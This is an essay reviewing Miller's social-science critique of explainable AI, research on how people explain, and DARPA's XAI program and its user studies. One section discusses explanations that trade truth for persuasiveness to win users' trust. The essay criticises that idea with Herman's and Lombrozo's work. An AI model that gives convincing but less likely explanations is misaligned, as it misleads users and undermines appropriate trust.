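# Tim Miller's social-science critique of explainable AI and DARPA's human-centered XAI program

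## What did Miller say was wrong with explainable AI, and what was the evidence?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. It dates back to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that reasoned by logical inference over more or less readable symbols. These programs could print the steps of their reasoning, which researchers used as the basis for explanations. But users often needed something else. Gunning and Aha (2019) point out in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that a summary of a system's inner workings is not yet a sufficient explanation. Machine learning then made the problem harder, because a deep neural network forms its own internal representation of a task from data and has no readable steps to print.

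In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Department of Defense's research agency, published a call for proposals titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. David Gunning founded and managed the XAI program, and work ran from May 2017 to 2021. The program aimed to help end users understand AI systems, manage them and trust them appropriately, which means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. One such user is an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to follow up an algorithm's recommendation.

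Tim Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, wrote his critique in 2017 for a workshop on explainable AI. He wrote it with Liz Sonenberg, from his department, and Piers Howe, from the university's school of psychology.

### The argument

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, argued that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves rather than for the people who would have to use them. They included themselves in this criticism ("most of us as AI researchers"). Miller (2020) still addressed his colleagues as "fellow inmates" in a talk also titled *Explainable AI*.

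The "inmates" come from Cooper's (2004) book on software design, *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*. Cooper blamed the misery of using high-tech products on an accidental takeover of the industry by technical experts, who decide the form of a product although they are "the people least equipped to determine it". He argued that programmers, whom he called *Homo logicus* half in jest, want different things from other people, not that they are lazy. They will give up simplicity to get control, and success to get understanding, so a programmer who designs for his own tastes produces something that suits programmers.

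Miller and his colleagues thought the parallel was real, even if the title was a joke. They wrote that if the people who understand a model best also decide what counts as a good explanation of it, the result will fail in many cases. An expert already knows what the inputs mean, how the model was trained and which outputs are routine. If an explanation leaves these things out, the expert fills them in without noticing, and so cannot tell by introspection whether a lay user could follow it. In the 2020 talk, Miller's example of work done without studies of people was a saliency map, which marks the pixels that counted most towards an image classifier's answer. An engineer can learn something about the network from it, but it is much less clear what a patient or a nurse should conclude.

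The proposed remedy was for researchers to build their methods on what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists already know about how people explain things to one another, and to evaluate the results with user studies, experiments that measure how an explanation affects the people who receive it.

### The survey

To show that neither was happening enough, Miller and his two co-authors scored the papers on a reading list. The organisers of the workshop at the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence had asked researchers to send in related papers, and by 16 May 2017 the workshop's web page listed 23. Miller and his colleagues chose this list because the community had compiled it and because they had contributed nothing to it themselves. They excluded a survey of research on human explanation by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo because it was part of the literature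 they wanted the field to read. They judged five of the other 22 papers to be off topic, which left 17.

Each paper got a "data driven" score from 0 to 2. For a 1, the paper had to cite at least one work that met three conditions: human explanation was among its main topics, it backed its claims with data from experiments on human behaviour, and it either appeared outside computer science or added to the understanding of explanation in general. For a 2, the paper also had to describe an explanation-generating algorithm derived from such research. All other papers got a 0. A separate "validation" score was 1 if the paper's own evaluation used data from human behavioural studies and 0 otherwise.

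| 17 on-topic papers | Scored 0 | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | No score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data driven | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 (the authors could not find a cited article) |
| Validation | 10 | 4 | not possible | 3 (reviews or position papers, with nothing to test) |

Miller and colleagues summarize these numbers slightly incorrectly. They write that "only four articles referenced relevant social science research" and that only one of them truly built a model on it. But a paper must meet every condition for a 1 before it can score 2, so five papers cited such research. The paper that scored 2 is a 2005 article on explanation in case-based reasoning (a method that solves new problems by adapting old solutions). In the appendix, Miller and colleagues label it a survey and exempt it from validation for that reason. If it presents no algorithm of its own, then under a strict reading of the rules it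 should not have scored 2, and no on-topic paper on the list had built a method from social science.

More strikingly, the paper-by-paper scores in the appendix show that no on-topic paper both cited the relevant research and reported testing its explanations on people, though the authors do not point this out. Four papers reported tests but cited none of the research, while five cited it without reporting a test (two of those five were exempt). The only paper on the list with full marks was about how machines can learn concepts from few examples, which was off topic.

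The authors called the survey merely illustrative and "not intended to be even close to comprehensive", though they added that it matched their wider reading. The list does seem to fairly represent what people in the field thought relevant, since eight of its 23 items also appear among the references in DARPA's call. But some items date back as far as 1991, so the list doesn't show only the state of the field in 2017. The authors also did the scoring themselves, knowing what they hoped to find, and they report no check by an independent reader. They did publish every score, which partly makes up for this.

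The bigger weakness is the small number of papers. Of the 14 that were not exempt, four, or 29 percent, had tested on people. Even if the 14 were a random sample, which they were not, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8 to 58 percent. It suggests that probably only a minority of papers test on people, but it does not support the authors' stronger claim that "serious human behavioural experiments are not currently being undertaken", unless "serious" refers to a standard missing from their scoring rules.

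A score of 0 did not mean that a paper was poor. One paper with a 0 for "data driven" was the 2016 work by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin that introduced LIME, a method that treats a model as a black box and infers a simple, approximate explanation from how its outputs change when the input changes. Miller and colleagues called this work remarkable. Ribeiro's group had not borrowed a theory of explanation from psychology, but they had run a series of experiments with people and worked out for themselves what their users found helpful. Miller and colleagues wanted researchers to know something about their audience, wherever that knowledge came from. They argued that many researchers will not always need to work out such an understanding themselves, or be able to, and that in those cases the existing social science is a sound place to start.

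They also said explicitly that they were not asking for a user study in every paper. Proxy studies, which stand in for tests on people, are a valid way to evaluate an explanation method early in its development, and some problems in the field are purely computational. They wanted a test on people eventually, or, as Miller put it in 2020, "at some point!" This affects how to interpret any count of untested papers, including the one they made, because a field could follow their advice fully and still publish many papers without a user study.

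Miller used stronger language in the abstract of a talk in the workshop proceedings *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), where he promised to demonstrate that most work in explainable AI "is ignorant of the social sciences". In the 2017 paper, the claim was only that there was "considerable scope" to bring in more results from those fields.

### Does the complaint still hold?

Eight years later, a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory applied Miller's validation score to far more papers. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) presented the results in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They spent three months with a professional librarian refining a search of Scopus, a large database of research papers and preprints. The search returned 18,254 papers with "XAI", or a phrase such as "explainable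 AI" or "interpretable machine learning", in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also had a phrase such as "human evaluation", "user test" or "end-user feedback". Three people scored each of the 253 papers. They set 16 aside as off topic and found a test on people in 128 and none in the other 109.

The paper's title is based on a share of 0.7 percent, or 128 of 18,254 papers. A news item from MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports 126 papers, which rounds to the same share. The team had expected about 30 or 40 percent.

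The 0.7 percent figure is almost certainly too low. Nobody on the team read the other 18,001 papers, which were counted as untested because their titles and abstracts contained none of the search phrases. Those phrases don't include "user study", the most common name for this kind of test. A paper whose abstract reports a user study with 60 participants would therefore be counted as untested if it used none of the listed phrases. The total is also too broad because it includes work that uses explanations for scientific discovery, where the team concedes that wider testing on people is probably unnecessary. The team anticipated doubts about the figure and replied that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7 percent.

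Other counts suggest that the error may be larger than that. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed some 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five included a user study, while one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few convincing examples. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as the Lincoln Laboratory search found in the whole literature. One in five is the better estimate for papers that propose a new method at a good conference. The rate may well be lower across all papers labelled explainable AI, but there is no good reason to think it is below 1 percent.

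One in five is still low, and it is no better than the four in 14 on the 2017 reading list, though the samples differ too much to say that things have got worse. Suh and colleagues misreport that earlier result. They write that none of the papers in Miller's survey included empirical testing, but Miller credits five with it in his appendix, four of them on topic.

They found that 13 of the 128 papers that did pass did not report how many people took part. Many recruited students to stand in for pilots or doctors, and some had only two or three domain experts. Many only asked participants whether they found the system explainable, yes or no, or whether they preferred it to a plainly worse alternative. Participants can answer yes to such questions without understanding the system. Pičulin and colleagues reviewed a larger collection and also found most user studies weak, with too little detail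 for others to reproduce them and no discussion of their limitations.

Suh's team has no figures yet on the other half of the complaint, the neglect of social science. They postponed the "data driven" score to later work, partly because they found its rules unclear about which computer science papers should count. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) surveys 97 papers from leading conferences, all of which evaluated explanations with people. One would most expect these researchers to have read some psychology, but even they made hardly any use of cognitive or social science. Miller's appendix showed a split between researchers who test explanations on people and those who read social science, and that split seems to have lasted.

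These are all counts of papers, and none measures whether technical people, left to themselves, explain things for other technical people, as Cooper's analogy suggests. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, came much closer with two experiments on 194 graduate students, most of whom had already worked or interned as data scientists or done research in the field. The students had to explain a hypothetical device that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In the second experiment, the instructions specified two documents and their readers, a handbook for nurses and volunteers and a handout for patients.

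Nahar and colleagues judged that 88 percent of the solutions would make sense only to someone with expertise in machine learning. In the first experiment, nearly every explanation of a single diagnosis (98 percent) was an image with highlighted pixels or regions, like Miller's saliency map, and almost half of the explanations for patients did not describe what the highlighting meant. One student printed the numerical importance of each pixel in the top row of the image. The fuller version of the assignment's policy required language at an eighth-grade reading level, and four of the explanations for patients met that requirement. When compliance counted toward the grade, students complied with more of the policy's items, but their explanations still required as much technical knowledge as before. One participant objected that engineers should spend their time on "actual systems" instead of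 documentation, a remark that would fit in Cooper's book, which Nahar and colleagues cite.

The experiment has weaknesses. The course had taught mainly technical tools, including LIME, so students would naturally use those. The students also lacked the access to doctors and patients that a company's developers might have. The researchers judged the results themselves, and although they had interviewed clinicians and patients beforehand, they admit that they may be harsher judges than ordinary users. Even allowing generously for all this, 88 percent is far from what one would expect if technical skill brought with it a sense of what a lay reader needs.

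## What does research on human explanation offer AI?

Technical skill may not teach developers what lay readers need from an explanation, so Miller (2017) looked to philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. His review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, covers more than 250 publications and appeared in a journal in 2019. He drew four findings from them that he believed most AI researchers did not know. Explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. People select one or two causes to mention out of a great many. Explanations are social, because an explainer fits them to the person receiving them. And citing a probability satisfies people less than citing a cause.

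These findings rest on a distinction between finding the causes of an event, choosing which of them to mention, and conveying the choice to someone. Miller thought that much of the work in explainable AI covered only the first step. In his terms, a program that displays the whole causal chain behind a decision has attributed causes but has not explained the decision, because most lay users could not turn the chain into an explanation. He added that finding the causes is often the easiest part, because a computer model holds them in a formal and accessible form. That is fair for a planning program or an expert system, but much less true of a deep neural network, where it can be hard to say what caused an output.

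### Contrast

A contrastive question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is the alternative the questioner has in mind. The philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil. People often leave the foil unstated. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "rather than leave it closed", in which case "because she was hot" is a good answer. But if the question means "rather than turn on the air conditioning", the same answer is useless, since being hot would explain either action equally well.

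Lipton's Difference Condition sets out what an answer must contain. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller illustrates contrastive questions with an imaginary program that sorts images of arthropods by a few features:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
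| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Suppose a user asks why a program labelled an image as a spider rather than a beetle. The program can answer that the animal has eight legs, whereas beetles have six. Now suppose the user asks why it chose "fly" rather than "beetle". Having six legs is part of what makes the animal a fly, but beetles also have six, so the number of legs doesn't explain the choice. Flies and beetles also match on stingers, compound eyes and wings. They differ only in the number of eyes, so the program should answer that this animal has five eyes, whereas beetles have two.

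In the spider question, spiders and beetles differ in four of the five features, and the Difference Condition gives no reason to mention the legs before the wings. Germund Hesslow, who published a similar theory before Lipton, held that the best explanation brings out the most differences. That would mean listing all four, but Miller's program lists only one. Contrast narrows the candidate causes, sometimes to one, but often leaves several to choose from.

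Contrastive explanation has practical advantages for a developer. The program can answer fully without identifying every cause of its output, and a user who names a foil, the alternative outcome they have in mind, also reveals which part of the model they do not understand. But users often just ask "Why P?". Reading this as "Why P rather than not-P?" does not help, because Lipton showed that a full answer would then have to include every cause of P. Miller suggests using the normal case as the foil. If a program diagnoses a patient with glaucoma, an eye disease, it could compare the patient with typical people who do not have it.

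Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber argue that some questions have no foil. They distinguish contrastive questions, which ask why an object has one property rather than another, why two objects differ, or why one object has changed over time, from plain questions about a single fact, which need an unbroken causal chain as their answer. In their view, people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them and plain ones when they are curious how a fact fits into the world.

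Miller reports this dissent but still writes that people "request only contrastive explanations", which goes further than his evidence. In one experiment he cites, Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a category. Those who explained listed fewer features and concentrated on the ones that set the category apart. Explaining therefore seems to draw attention to differences, but this doesn't show that every "why" question has a foil. An inspector who must approve a system, for example, may want the whole causal chain.

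### Selection

The whole causal chain is usually too long to recite. The psychologist Denis Hilton drew one for a story of a few paragraphs that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had used in an experiment, and it contained over 20 events and 30 causes. In the story, a truck hits the car of a Mr Jones and kills him. Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to imagine that they belonged to Jones's family and to finish a sentence beginning "If only". Participants tended to wish away the route in the version where Jones drove home an unusual way, and the early start in the version where he left early. When they sympathised instead with the family of the truck's teenage driver, who was on drugs, they more often wished away something the teenager had done.

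Hilton and Ben Slugoski built the preference for unusual causes into their abnormal conditions model. In this model, an explainer picks out the condition that departs from what both parties take for granted. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. "Because of faulty seals" is a better explanation than "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere", although the explosion needed both, because oxygen is present at every launch and most shuttles do not have faulty seals. This amounts to Lipton's condition with a normal launch as the foil.

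People also favour intentional causes, even over abnormal ones that lie closer to the event. Hilton and colleagues gave participants accounts of an accident on an icy road. In different versions, the ice came from water someone had sprayed on purpose, water someone had put there unintentionally, or a storm. Participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm as the worst. Blame also affects these judgments. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann described a department in which only administrative assistants may take pens from the cupboard. A professor and an assistant each take one, and none are left. Participants rated the professor as a cause of the shortage more than three times as strongly as the assistant.

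Some of this work is in a form that software can use. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern define the responsibility of a cause for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. In a 6–5 vote, every vote for the winner is decisive, so N is 0 and each of those six voters has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado tested the formula on teams whose members had to count triangles in an image. It fit participants' judgments of responsibility better than two rival models did.

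Miller suggests that developers could also label a predictive model's features that record intentional acts and give them priority in explanations. People tend to favor intentional causes, but that is a poor reason to put them first. Suppose a model predicts road accidents mainly from temperature and gives little weight to reports of vandalism. An explanation that put vandalism first would appeal to listeners but misrepresent how the model works. The preference for abnormal causes is safer to follow, provided that the program selects from inputs that affected its output.

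### Probability

Miller writes that truth and likelihood matter, but he objects to offering a statistic as an explanation. His heading for this finding, "Probabilities probably don't matter", is less careful than the text below it. A student who asks why she got 50 percent in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50 percent. Miller also holds, based partly on experiments about simplicity, that the most likely explanation is not always the best one for a person.

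Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a stomach virus. Lombrozo (2007) pointed out in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* that this preference may have nothing to do with simplicity, because one cause can easily be more likely than three together. The ratings that Read and Marcus-Newhall collected support this point. By the participants' own estimates, the complex explanation was less probable than the simple one in every story.

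Lombrozo separated the two factors by asking participants to explain an alien's two symptoms, using invented diseases on a planet of 750 aliens. One disease caused both symptoms, while two other diseases caused one each. When participants knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96 percent chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. Lombrozo then told 144 students how many aliens had each disease, using eight sets of numbers. In the most lopsided set, 50 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, and 610 and 620 had the other two. An alien's chance of having the single disease was then 50/750, or about 7 percent, while its chance of having both of the others, if the diseases were independent, was 610/750 × 620/750, or about 67 percent. The two-disease explanation was ten times as likely, yet 39 percent of participants still chose the single disease.

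Participants did take the probabilities into account, and fewer chose the single disease as it became less likely. As a group, they behaved roughly like someone who weighs the evidence correctly but starts with odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of the simpler explanation. For example, when the single disease was half as likely as the pair, the odds fell to 4 × 1/2, or 2 to 1. At those odds, two thirds of participants should choose the single disease, and 67 percent did.

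Even this preference for simpler explanations weakened when Lombrozo made the likelihoods easier to compare. In another experiment, she also told participants how many aliens had both of the other diseases. Only 17 percent then chose the simpler, less likely explanation, compared with 61 percent of those who received the same base rates without that number. The preference also depends on how causes and effects are connected. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They favored the simple explanation most when there were two independent effects to explain and less when there was only one. Under a third causal structure, they favored the complex explanation.

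Miller's heading is therefore misleading as advice. People use probabilities when they get them in a convenient form, and a program that has the joint figure can state it.

### Conversation

Hilton thought that earlier theories of attribution had left out the listener. *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (Hilton, 1991) outlines a model in which an explanation has to follow the rules of conversation as well as be causally correct. The explainer works out why something happened, then tries to close a gap in the other person's knowledge. Hilton took the rules from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims cover quality (say only what you believe and have evidence for), quantity (say as much as the other person needs and no more), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear and orderly). An explainer who follows them will leave out what the listener already knows, even if it is a major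 cause.

Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993), in *Attribution in conversational context*, tested whether people do this. Their participants read a report about George, whom the police had charged with assault after a fight at school, and about the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained the assault to a researcher posing as another participant, who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances, or about neither. Participants tended to pick a single abnormal factor that they thought the listener did not know about.

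Halpern and Judea Pearl describe the same behaviour formally. They represent a listener's knowledge as the set of situations the listener considers possible, and an explanation as information that rules out enough of these to identify the cause. A program that applies this needs a record of what its user knows. Miller points out that Alison Cawsey's EDGE, a system from the early 1990s that explained complex principles in dialogue, kept such a record. It asked users what they knew and drew conclusions from their requests for clarification, though only a few people tried it and it had no formal evaluation. Later work on machine learning mostly dropped the idea, but some researchers have since returned to it, and *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) applies Miller's social account to models that process images and text together.

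Saying too much can also do harm. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked participants to predict the grades of a student named David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant details about David made the predictions less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared when Tetlock and colleagues told participants the details were a random selection, which suggests that listeners normally assume whatever they hear is relevant. A long list of feature weights could weaken the effect of the important items in the same way. But short explanations carry a risk too. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) warn in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* that users may infer incorrect information that an explanation never stated, and they propose giving explanations in complementary pairs.

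### Should AI explain things the way people do?

One reason Miller expected findings about people to carry over to machines is a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a film of moving triangles and a circle. The viewers described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. If people treat even triangles this way, they will probably expect an AI system to explain itself in human terms. Miller mostly makes the modest claim that human explanation is a "useful starting point".

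In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller writes that if the aim is to win trust, an explanation that is less likely to be true but "more convincing to the explainee" may sometimes be the better choice. He later adds that simplicity, generality and fit with prior beliefs should then count "beside or even above likelihood".

One of Lombrozo's experiments suggests that a satisfying but improbable explanation can leave people with a worse grasp of the facts. She had 108 participants watch screens of healthy and sick aliens instead of reading numbers, and afterwards asked them how common each disease was. In the version where the single disease was half as likely as the pair, participants who still chose it as the explanation estimated on average that 19 percent of aliens had it. Those who chose the pair estimated 8 percent, and the true figure was just under 7. Lombrozo inferred from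 the pattern of errors that the choice of explanation had distorted the estimates, rather than the reverse.

User studies, which Miller and his co-authors proposed as a remedy in 2017, may not catch this. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. People trust and understand a model better when it matches their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation can score well in a user study because it agrees with the mistake. Researchers then copy the methods that scored well, which spreads the bias through the field. Herman reported no experiment, so this is a hypothesis. But *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which repeats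 Herman's warning, also describes a consensus that good explanations "overlap with human intuitions", and cites Miller among others.

Herman's main proposal was to build explanations in two steps. A developer might first fit a decision tree 40 levels deep that follows the model as closely as possible, and then cut it to 10 levels for the reader. The developer can check the first tree against the model without involving users, and can see how much accuracy the cut costs. Another proposal was to add a penalty to the quantity that the explanation method minimises:

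*C* × Σ(*u* − *e*)²

Here *u* is the output the user expects in a given case, *e* is the output the explanation predicts, and *C*, between 0 and 1, is the user's tendency to trust their own judgment over the explanation. A larger *C* moves the explanation closer to what the user already believes, but the developer controls how far it moves. Herman conceded that information about users' knowledge is expensive to collect and always incomplete.

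The distinction's weakness is that it puts omissions and false statements in the same category. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) separate them by calling an explanation sound to the extent that its contents are true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. The explanation "eight legs rather than six" can be perfectly sound although it is incomplete, while one that gives a convincing but less likely cause is probably unsound.

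Kulesza and colleagues tried out different mixtures of the two on 17 people with no background in computer science. A program recommended up to eight songs to each of them, with explanations on paper, and the researchers then assessed each person's mental model, meaning their own understanding of how the program worked. The program chose songs by combining 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations showed a sample of these trees, while the least sound replaced them with a rule about a single feature, such as loudness. (Miller describes the study as if the recommendations themselves had become worse, but the researchers simplified only the explanations.)

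Explanations that were both sound and complete produced three of the four best mental models. Complete but unsound explanations came second on average, but they received the three lowest trust scores. One participant could not understand why loudness kept coming up in the explanations. The low trust scores are the opposite of what one would expect from Miller's remark about trust, though each group had only four or five members, and participants might not have noticed a subtler falsehood.

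Sound but incomplete explanations led to some of the worst mental models, but this is not a fair test of whether explanations should select one or two causes. The participants were trying to learn how a whole system worked, whereas Miller's survey is mainly about answering a question about one decision. The incomplete explanations also showed several decision trees with several features each, rather than a single well-chosen cause.

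Miller's text allows a reply to Herman. He calls truth necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and Grice's maxim of quality forbids saying what one believes to be false. On this reading, the program starts with a set of true or likely causes, and human preferences only determine which of them it mentions. Miller also separates explaining how a system reached a decision from justifying the decision, which means arguing that it was good. Persuading a user with an unlikely cause would be closer to justification.

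He expects users to be wary, too, since they know that designers want their trust. An experiment he cites suggests that this is a weak safeguard. David Dodd and Jeffrey Bradshaw gave participants an account of a car accident that came either from the driver or from a neutral bystander. Participants later remembered false assumptions in the bystander's account as facts, even when they had seen the correct facts themselves, but they did not do this with the driver's account. A system that people regard as neutral could mislead them in the same way.

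The reply works for explaining by contrast, choosing among true causes and adapting to the listener, because none of these requires a falsehood. It is hard to reconcile with the passages that put trust above likelihood. Those passages also conflict with DARPA's goal of appropriate trust, since an explanation that convinces people whether or not the system is right cannot help them decide when to rely on it.

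## Did DARPA's program avoid the mistake Miller described?

Miller and his colleagues aimed their 2017 critique at the field, not at DARPA's program. In its call for proposals the year before, DARPA had already asked for a team of psychologists and for tests on people. It also referred bidders to two of Lombrozo's reviews of research on explanation. Miller and his colleagues quoted with approval a passage from the call about the most demanding of three levels of evaluation. Developers could run automated checks at any time, try their explanations on crowd workers perhaps once a month, and hold "human-in-the-loop" tests on more complex tasks once a year. The quotation replaces the word "annually" with an ellipsis, so readers of the paper did not learn how rarely DARPA expected those tests to happen.

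In 2019, Gunning and Aha in turn cited Miller's survey as an example of research on explainability from the perspective of cognitive psychology. They added that the program drew on "the vast body of research and expertise in the social sciences".

DARPA therefore knew about the problem before Miller described it. The program met one of his two demands and partly met the other. Its teams tested explanations on people on a very large scale, but they only partly based those explanations on theories of how humans explain things.

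### The design of the program

Eleven teams built explainable systems. DARPA wanted each team to combine a machine learning group with a group working on human-computer interaction, and expected to pay each one between $800,000 and $2 million a year. A twelfth team, led from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory served as the evaluator.

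The developers worked on two kinds of problem. In data analytics, a system picks out items of interest in a mass of images, video and text, and an analyst decides which to pursue. In autonomy, a system learns to carry out missions in a simulator, and an operator decides which future tasks to give it. Three teams worked on both, three on autonomy only and five on analytics only. For the first 18 months, the teams chose their own test problems. DARPA planned to spend the remaining 30 months comparing the teams on common problems.

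In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey names the psychology team's four main members as himself, Robert Hoffman of the Florida institute, Gary Klein of the company MacroCognition and Shane Mueller of Michigan Technological University. DARPA asked the team to summarise the psychological theories of explanation, turn those theories into a computational model, and check the model's predictions against the developers' results.

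### What the psychologists delivered

The team finished a first literature review in February 2018 and a much longer version, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a year later. The longer version covers work from philosophy, psychology, linguistics and the study of teams, along with the history of expert systems and tutoring programs. In it, Mueller and colleagues recommend Miller's survey for its account of theories of explanation in the philosophy of science.

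Much of Mueller and colleagues' advice concerns experiments. They wanted AI researchers to report their studies as psychologists do, with details of the participants, instructions, tasks and control conditions. They also wanted researchers to measure how well the person and the machine work together, because neither the AI's accuracy nor the user's performance alone shows this. They warned that a participant who has to work out what an explanation means is doing part of the explaining, so an experiment may measure the participant's effort as well as the quality of the explanation. Mueller and colleagues were stricter about persuasion than Miller had been in his remarks about trust. They accepted that explanations often aim to persuade, but held that persuasion should come only from understanding how the AI works and what mistakes it can make.

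The team also drew up a model of what happens when a system explains itself. It is a descriptive model, one that sets out in words and diagrams how explanation works. The user receives an explanation, which changes their mental model of the system. A better mental model improves their performance with the system. The explanation may produce trust or mistrust at first, which should give way to appropriate trust. Researchers can measure something at each step:

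| Step | Measure |
|---|---|
| The user receives an explanation | Goodness: does the explanation meet criteria set in advance? Satisfaction: how complete, useful and accurate does the user find it? |
| The user's mental model changes | Can the user predict what the system will do in new situations? |
| The user works with the system | How well does the user perform the task? |
| The user's trust changes | Does the user know when to rely on the system and when not to? |

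Most of these measures predate the team. DARPA had listed satisfaction, mental models, task performance and trust in Gunning's slides for bidders in August 2016, with "extra credit" for systems whose mistakes a user could find and correct. The psychologists put the measures in causal order and separated the goodness of an explanation from the user's satisfaction with it. That helps researchers detect the explanations Herman warned about, which please users without informing them. An explanation is probably of this kind if satisfaction rises but users predict the system no better than before.

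The model does not give the size of any of these effects or help a developer choose between two explanations before testing them. DARPA had wanted a computational model for that, a program or formula that predicts how well an explanation will work. The team was to deliver one after 24 months and then show each year that it could predict the results of the developers' explanations.

This part of the plan seems to have failed. The schedule that Gunning and Aha published in 2019 listed the team's task as a "theoretical model" of explanation and no longer used the word "computational". Clancey lists reviews, recommendations and an account of explanation as exploration among the team's publications, but no title suggests a program that makes predictions. The clearest evidence comes from Patrick Shafto, who had led the program's Rutgers University team. In 2022, after the program had ended, Yang,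 Folke and Shafto wrote in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* that no computationally precise theory of how people interpret AI explanations yet existed. Without a computational model, the third task could not go ahead as DARPA had defined it, because a diagram makes no numerical predictions to check.

### Tests on people

The Naval Research Laboratory, with the psychologists' help, gave the developers a template for their first experiments. In three conditions, participants would use the explainable system with no explanations, full explanations, or partial explanations. In the fourth, they would use a standard system that could not explain itself. Comparing the first two conditions shows whether the explanations help, and the partial condition shows which features of the explanations matter. The standard system is included because making a model explainable may reduce its accuracy,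 and people might do better with a more accurate system that offers no explanations.

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, according to slides by Matt Turek, who led the program with Gunning (Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*). Researchers guided 1,900 of them in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85 percent, took part unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Few other projects in explainable AI have probably come near this total. But crowd workers are rarely intelligence analysts or drone operators, and DARPA had planned from the start to use "surrogate users". In one exception, Rutgers and GE Healthcare tested radiologists on a system that diagnosed collapsed lungs and explained its diagnoses by showing similar images from its training data. The radiologists were better at predicting the system's diagnosis than at diagnosing the condition themselves.

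Turek drew several lessons from the studies:

- Users prefer a system that explains its decisions to one that does not.
- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need them.
- They help more when the AI is wrong, and are especially valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting them can make people perform worse.
- Users trust a system significantly more if they can also give it advice.

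Turek gives no effect sizes for these lessons. The first and last do not show that users trusted the system appropriately, which was one of the program's goals. The third is the most useful for that goal, because users need help most when they should not rely on the system.

### Four ways to explain a tank

Some of these lessons come from an experiment at Oregon State University. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues recruited 124 people who were not computer science majors and had never taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which an AI agent controls a tank surrounded by four objects, some friendly and some hostile, and must attack one of them each turn. The agent had learned by trial and error to choose the action with the highest expected future score.

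To make its choices explainable, the researchers had the agent estimate six kinds of reward separately, such as the points for destroying an enemy fort or the penalty for damaging a friendly one. The value of an action is the sum of these estimates:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*<sub>*c*</sub>(*s*, *a*)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the action and *c* the kind of reward. One group of participants saw the estimates as bars, so they could compare the gains and losses the agent predicted for each attack. A second group saw saliency maps of the objects and properties that most affected the estimates. To make the maps, the researchers changed one property at a time, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and recorded how much the agent's output changed. A third group saw both explanations, and a control group saw only the agent's actions and the score.

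For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions for the main concepts and for errors.

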